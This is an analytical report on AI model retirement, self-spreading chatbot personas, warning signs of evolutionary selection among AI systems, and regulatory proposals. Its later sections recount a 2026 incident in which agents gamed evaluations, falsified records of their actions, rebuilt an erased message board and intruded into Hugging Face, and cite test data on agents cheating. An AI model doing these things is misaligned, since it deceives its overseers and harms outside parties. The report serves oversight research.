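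Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. 量子位 reports that paying users can still talk to it. Its interview responses included a request to keep writing down its thoughts, and a few weeks later Anthropic gave it a blog.

Even a model with 5 trillion parameters would fit on one large hard disk, but running it would take dozens of data-centre chips. That is why Anthropic still retires models, and why Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wants practical ways to preserve access as well as weights. Mowshowitz still praises Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights as more than any other laboratory had offered. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

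A stored model has no copies in use, so its fitness is zero while nobody runs it. The developer still decides whether to run it again. But the developer also has one more file to protect from theft, and the promise to preserve the model doesn't cover what happens to the file if the company fails.

### A service that outlived its company

Character.AI, which let people talk to chatbots with invented personalities, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Earlier that year, it had settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. Its service kept running, and its creditors had a reason to want it sold as a working business.

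On 2 December, Character.ai announced a winning bid of more than $32 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the deal includes the app, the brand and the AI models, and users will keep their characters and chat histories. Accounts of people under 18 are excluded. A court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

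A model would normally be likely to shut down when its developer goes bankrupt, because nobody is left to pay for its chips. Here the users made the service worth buying. How much of that value lay in the models is unclear from the price, which also covers the accounts and conversations. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that attorneys general from 42 states moved to block an earlier version of the deal over children's privacy. They counted more than 21 million American accounts.

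The models may survive with fewer privacy and safety obligations. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, examined the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November, when the price was $10 million. Under it, Character.AI's assurances about user consent and age checks would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer did not commit to any privacy or safety rules afterwards. Character.AI now says the buyer will maintain its standards. Whether anyone can enforce that will depend largely on the judge's order.

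### Personas that get their users to spread them

The people who campaigned for GPT-4o wanted to keep a model they already had. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes chatbot personas that persuade people to create more personas like them.

Lopez read through hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, and found that from early April 2025 many users, mostly of GPT-4o, announced that they had "awakened" their chatbot. They began to post long texts the chatbot had written about spirals and AI consciousness. They also shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Other files, called "spores", describe one particular persona so that a user can bring it back in a new conversation or on another company's model.

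If seed prompts can recreate a persona as described, personas could evolve without anyone copying model weights. Seeds vary in wording, the personas they produce may resemble the original, and people share some seeds more than others. Retiring GPT-4o wouldn't end such a lineage, because its seeds would run on later models.

The evidence for this is suggestive but weak. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a persona of the expected kind, which is some evidence of heredity. The timing also suggests that the model was a cause. Reports rose sharply just after an update on 27 March, a month before the flattery update that people usually blame, and declined after GPT-4o's withdrawal in August.

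But Lopez searched for accounts that fitted the pattern and found few full transcripts, so the post can't show how common these cases were or how often the chatbot suggested spreading the persona before the user did. It also doesn't compare personas that generate requests to spread them with personas that don't, the comparison that would reveal selection.

A reader of the post raised a different objection, that people who share these texts may sincerely believe they are helping a conscious being in trouble. Leaving out this belief, the reader argued, would be like describing Christians without mentioning what Christianity teaches. Another reader replied that texts claiming a conscious being is in trouble would spread best whether or not the claim was true. Both can be right, because belief explains why a person shares a text, and how convincing each text is could explain which ones become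 common.

*Persona Parasitology*, a later post, discusses what the comparison with parasites predicts. One candidate prediction comes from a common idea in biology, that parasites which pass easily between hosts can harm each host more without dying out. Personas that spread through public seeds should then do more damage than personas that depend on one devoted user for years. Researchers could check this, but they would need users' consent to read the conversations.

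### When giving way is good practice

GPT-4o's second retirement is good evidence that a developer can still retire a model over the objections of users attached to it. OpenAI waited until few people chose the model, built some of what its users liked into its successors, and then did not reverse its decision. Over fourteen months, campaigners went from demanding the model's return to demanding only that OpenAI not delete it.

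When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, it may simply have been correcting a mistake, which would not be a failure of control. People who had built their work around the model had lost it overnight, and 量子位 cites reports that some autistic users relied on it to sort out their feelings and put them into words.

People may defend a harmful model as hard as a harmless one. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and saw the movement to save it as a symptom of that misalignment, because the model pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement. Families have sued OpenAI, and seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. The warmth that users wanted to keep is hard to separate from the behaviour alleged in those lawsuits.

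It matters whether a developer can withdraw a popular model at once if it turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI's policy for software developers allows shorter notice for safety reasons, but GPT-4o's retirement didn't test whether a quick withdrawal would work, because the company gave low usage as its reason. For ordinary retirements, longer notice should reduce users' resistance. GPT-4o's users got no time to adjust in August 2025 and about two weeks in 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4.5 would leave ChatGPT in 30 days and o3 in 90.

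## Warning signs that selection is overtaking design

OpenAI publicly announced each step of GPT-4o's retirement. Most of the changes that would let selection overtake design would leave fewer public traces, because the evidence would be in training logs, chip-rental accounts and release schedules, which companies mostly keep private. The table lists six signs and the latest reading for each.

| What is measured | Who holds the data | Latest reading | What could mislead |
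|---|---|---|---|
| Training choices that no person reviewed | The developer | No direct figure. OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays of research for each human workday in mid-August 2026 | Agents can do most of the work while people still make the choices |
| Running copies with no accountable operator | Data centres, internet providers, security companies | None confirmed outside experiments | The best-hidden copies are missing from any count |
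| Compute paid for by agents | Companies that rent out chips or process payments | No public accounts show an agent covering its costs | Owners may quietly subsidise an agent |
| Traits that grow across versions against the developer's stated aim | Developers and outside testers | Attempted cheating in UK tests: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Chance, and cheating that the tests miss |
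| Retired models still in use | The developer, or hosting sites for open-weight models | Software developers can use two versions of GPT-4o until January 2027 | A planned phase-out looks the same as a failure to withdraw a model |
| Generations shorter than the time needed to test them | Developers and outside testers | As little as five hours between versions of Cursor's coding model. An outside test report on GPT-6.2 Astra took two weeks | Small updates may need less testing, and testers may finish long before they publish |

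The workday figure, from an OpenAI blog post quoted by Fortune, means that people supplied about a quarter of the effort in the company's research organisation. Agents didn't necessarily make three-quarters of the decisions, because OpenAI describes its current system as an "automated research intern" that works on well-defined tasks under human direction. For a better measure, the developer could take a random sample of decisions about data, rewards and candidate models, and report how many a person checked beforehand and how often that person changed anything. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI argues that the public "needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing".

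The cheating rates come from cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, as reported in 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), a Chinese news article. The institute ran each model 475 times. The highest and lowest rates among the three OpenAI models differ by only about 1.3 standard errors, so they show no clear trend. The institute treats the rates as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss some cheating.

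The two-week figure for testing time is the gap between 17 November, when OpenAI published GPT-6.2's safety documentation, and 1 December, when the AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If every version needed two weeks of outside testing, a developer that released one every five hours would be 67 versions ahead when the first report came out. Cursor runs automatic tests on each version, so only the outside testing would fall behind.

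### Which signs come early enough

A warning sign is early if whoever sees it can still change the outcome by acting alone. Unreviewed training choices and short gaps between generations are both early signs, because the developer can restore human review or slow its releases.

An agent's income can also give some warning, because an agent that pays for its own compute has to save money before it can start a copy. An agent that steals its compute gives its hosts much less warning.

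A trait's growth is an early warning sign during training, when the developer can stop the run. It is still a fairly early sign in a closed model after release, because the developer can restore the previous version. It is a late sign among forks of an open-weight model, where the developer can do neither.

Copies running without an operator are a late sign that selection is overtaking design. If unauthorised copies double every three days, one copy becomes about ten in 10 days, the median time that Air and colleagues give for a company to detect an intrusion. By the time someone finds the first copy, there are probably others. The continued use of old open-weight models is also a late sign, because the developer lost control of them at release.

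Müller and colleagues argue against waiting until the risks are "conspicuously imminent". But early signs also appear in companies where nothing goes wrong, so acting on them will produce more false alarms. Late signs would convince more sceptics, but by then less could be done. It makes sense to answer early signs with cheap measures, such as more human review, and to keep expensive ones for cases where several signs appear together.

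### Telling selection from chance and design

Suppose researchers test 1,000 forks of open-weight models and find that 200 flatter users heavily. A year later, 260 of 1,000 do. If the true share were still 20%, chance in which forks were tested would typically shift the count by about 12.6, the standard error (the square root of 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8). The rise of 60 is 4.7 standard errors, or 3.2 if the original 200 also came from a sample, so that kind of chance is unlikely to explain it.

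The calculation assumes that the forks are independent, but forks of the same parent can share its traits. Suppose 75 of the 1,000 new forks inherited heavy flattery from one popular model, and 20% of the other 925 flatter heavily, as before. That gives 75 + 185 = 260 heavy flatterers, so one parent would account for the whole rise. We can't tell from a single family whether that parent is popular because it flatters, because it runs fast, or because a busy account happened to repackage it.

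Researchers with a family tree can do several things to separate the explanations:

- To allow for chance, they can count families instead of forks. If the 1,000 forks belong to 20 families of 50, and each family either flatters or doesn't, the standard error grows from 1.3 percentage points to 8.9. A rise of 6 points is then unremarkable.
- To look for selection, they can pair each flattering fork with a similar one from the same parent that doesn't flatter, and see which leaves more descendants. If flattery makes no difference, the flattering fork should win about half the time. It would win at least 15 of 20 pairs by luck only about 2% of the time.
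- To look for design, they can compare forks with their parents. If people who make forks are training them to flatter, the offspring will flatter more than their parents even when every parent has the same number of offspring. The Price equation counts this as transmission.
- To find out whether the developer is losing control, they also have to record who made each copy.

Variation is much easier to measure than any of this. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that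 another team was still using.

An almost eightyfold range in cheating rates gives selection plenty of variation to act on, but it doesn't show that selection is happening. If these two models were the only ones in use, their test scores would give an average cheating rate of 50.4% if Gemini 3.8 Flash had four-fifths of the use, and 13.2% if Astra did. Researchers therefore also need to know how each model's share of use is changing. To know whether cheating will last, they need records of which later models were trained from these ones or on their outputs.

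The changes visible within model families look more like design. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and the later Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Flash is Google's cheaper line, so they aren't directly comparable.

The four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. They deserve the closest watch because people other than the developer choose which forks to copy. Running the same test every few months on their most-copied forks and a sample of uncopied ones would show whether cheating helps a fork spread.

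### Rana and Singh's proposal

Rana and Singh want regulators to add an "evolvability risk assessment" to the checks they already make. It would examine the whole system around a model for five properties:

- whether the system can replicate or start new instances without a person
- whether changes to its prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies last and pass on
- what creates variation, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification
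- what does the selecting, such as rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market performance, survival or evasion
- what the system has access to, such as browsers, cloud computing, robots or an institution's workflows

Continual Harness, a research system, shows why testing can't wait for a new version. Its agent refines its own prompt, subagents, skills and memory during one continuous run, so a new version would never come.

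Developers of high-impact agents would also have to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges, reward models and deployment settings. They could release agents only under explicit limits. An agent could not acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself unsupervised. Every variant would run in a sandbox and carry a signature that the developer could revoke. An independent party would log its high-risk actions, and it would have to pass shutdown tests set in advance, including some under unfamiliar conditions.

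The lineage records are the best part of the proposal because they would supply data on descent, which cheating rates don't provide. Auditors could check most of the limits in an agent that a company hosts. With open-weight models, though, a developer can revoke a signature but can't delete the copies other people have downloaded.

The thresholds also contain no numbers. An ordinary coding agent that starts subagents, saves notes, edits its own tools and can use a command line already has most of the five properties in some form. Checking only whether each property is present would therefore flag a large share of today's products. An assessment would need to measure degree, such as how many generations a change lasts and how many copies an agent can start without approval. The list also puts benchmarks and evasion under the same property, although a developer that selects by its own benchmark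 is still breeding, while an agent that spreads by evading removal is in an ecosystem.

### Thresholds in laboratory policies and official rules

The thresholds AI laboratories set mostly concern what one model can do, while Rana and Singh ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" Automated research and replication are among the abilities that matter most for that question, and laboratories now give automated research more formal weight than replication.

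Anthropic has dropped replication from its ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI treats it as a research category, its label since April 2025 for abilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. The three areas that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does track are self-improvement, biological and chemical abilities, and cybersecurity. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assesses the model against the framework's High level for self-improvement.

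This ordering is reasonable if replication is still hard outside test environments, but it would allow each version of a model to be better at copying itself than the last without reaching any threshold that delays its release.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. It lists three further versions by the end of May, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite abandoned a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic's reason was that following such a rule while competitors carried on would not make the world safer.

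The new policy relies more on disclosure through a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. Version 3.4 sets out how outside reviewers examine those reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* finds the roadmap and reports valuable but largely dependent on what the company says about itself. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The new approach should make early signs easier to see, but it commits the company to do less in response to them.

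After OpenAI's agents intruded into Hugging Face in July, the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This time limit is directly relevant to how quickly a developer can correct a trait.

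Official rules can miss models that a company uses only internally. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, lists loss of control among the systemic risks they must assess. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work in the July breach. China's 2023 measures on generative AI exempt systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China. Unreviewed training choices, one of the earliest warning signs, arise in these internal systems.

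### Testing the signs on the July 2026 intrusion

The July intrusion began during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on an improvised message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, and they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored so they could cheat.

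The clearest sign was that a trait the developer did not want became more common. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level overall, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply. A developer that tracked only the overall rate would have missed this increase.

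Unreviewed training choices contributed to this. OpenAI's technical report describes training tasks that agents could not complete in the intended way. Some agents got around the restrictions and were rewarded for it, which made them more likely to do it again. Nobody had decided to reward that behaviour, and OpenAI identified these cases only when it investigated the incident.

OpenAI was also slow to correct the problem. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, and an internal team saw some of the activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but that the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July engineers repaired the affected software, which happened to erase the message board. Agents had built another by 8 July, a day after evaluations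 resumed. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, about eight weeks after the internal team saw some of the activity.

Outside review took even longer. METR's investigators concentrated on about a week of activity and published their report more than six weeks after that week ended. They had around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. They also depended on OpenAI to supply the data and agree on the questions.

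OpenAI reports that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The system had not been running on these evaluations. The result is encouraging, but the company improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the system may do less well on new kinds of misbehaviour.

The other signs were absent. OpenAI had launched the agents, so they had an accountable operator, even if the company didn't know what they were doing. The agents used other organisations' machines without permission but didn't pay for compute, and no retired models were involved.

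The attack was not evolution, because the agents didn't reproduce and their weights stayed fixed during the evaluation. Agents joined because they read messages from other agents and decided to help. More than 90% of those who had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began soon took part. Ideas did spread and improve. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified records of their actions using techniques shared on the board. But agents developed those techniques deliberately, and copying a technique didn't produce more agents.

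The earlier training was closer to breeding with an unwanted result, because OpenAI wrote the rewards and they strengthened cheating. The agents that rebuilt the message board came from a model trained while the original board existed, so erasing the board removed the messages but not what the model had learned in training.

The behaviour could have entered a longer process of selection if later models had inherited it and developers had favoured those models for their high scores. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the research model would have been used to develop public ones, for example by generating their training data. The research model already had descendants inside the company, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. Four days later, staff shut down one more version from the same family, which had still been handling a little traffic.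 A complete lineage record of the kind Rana and Singh propose would have listed that version from the start.
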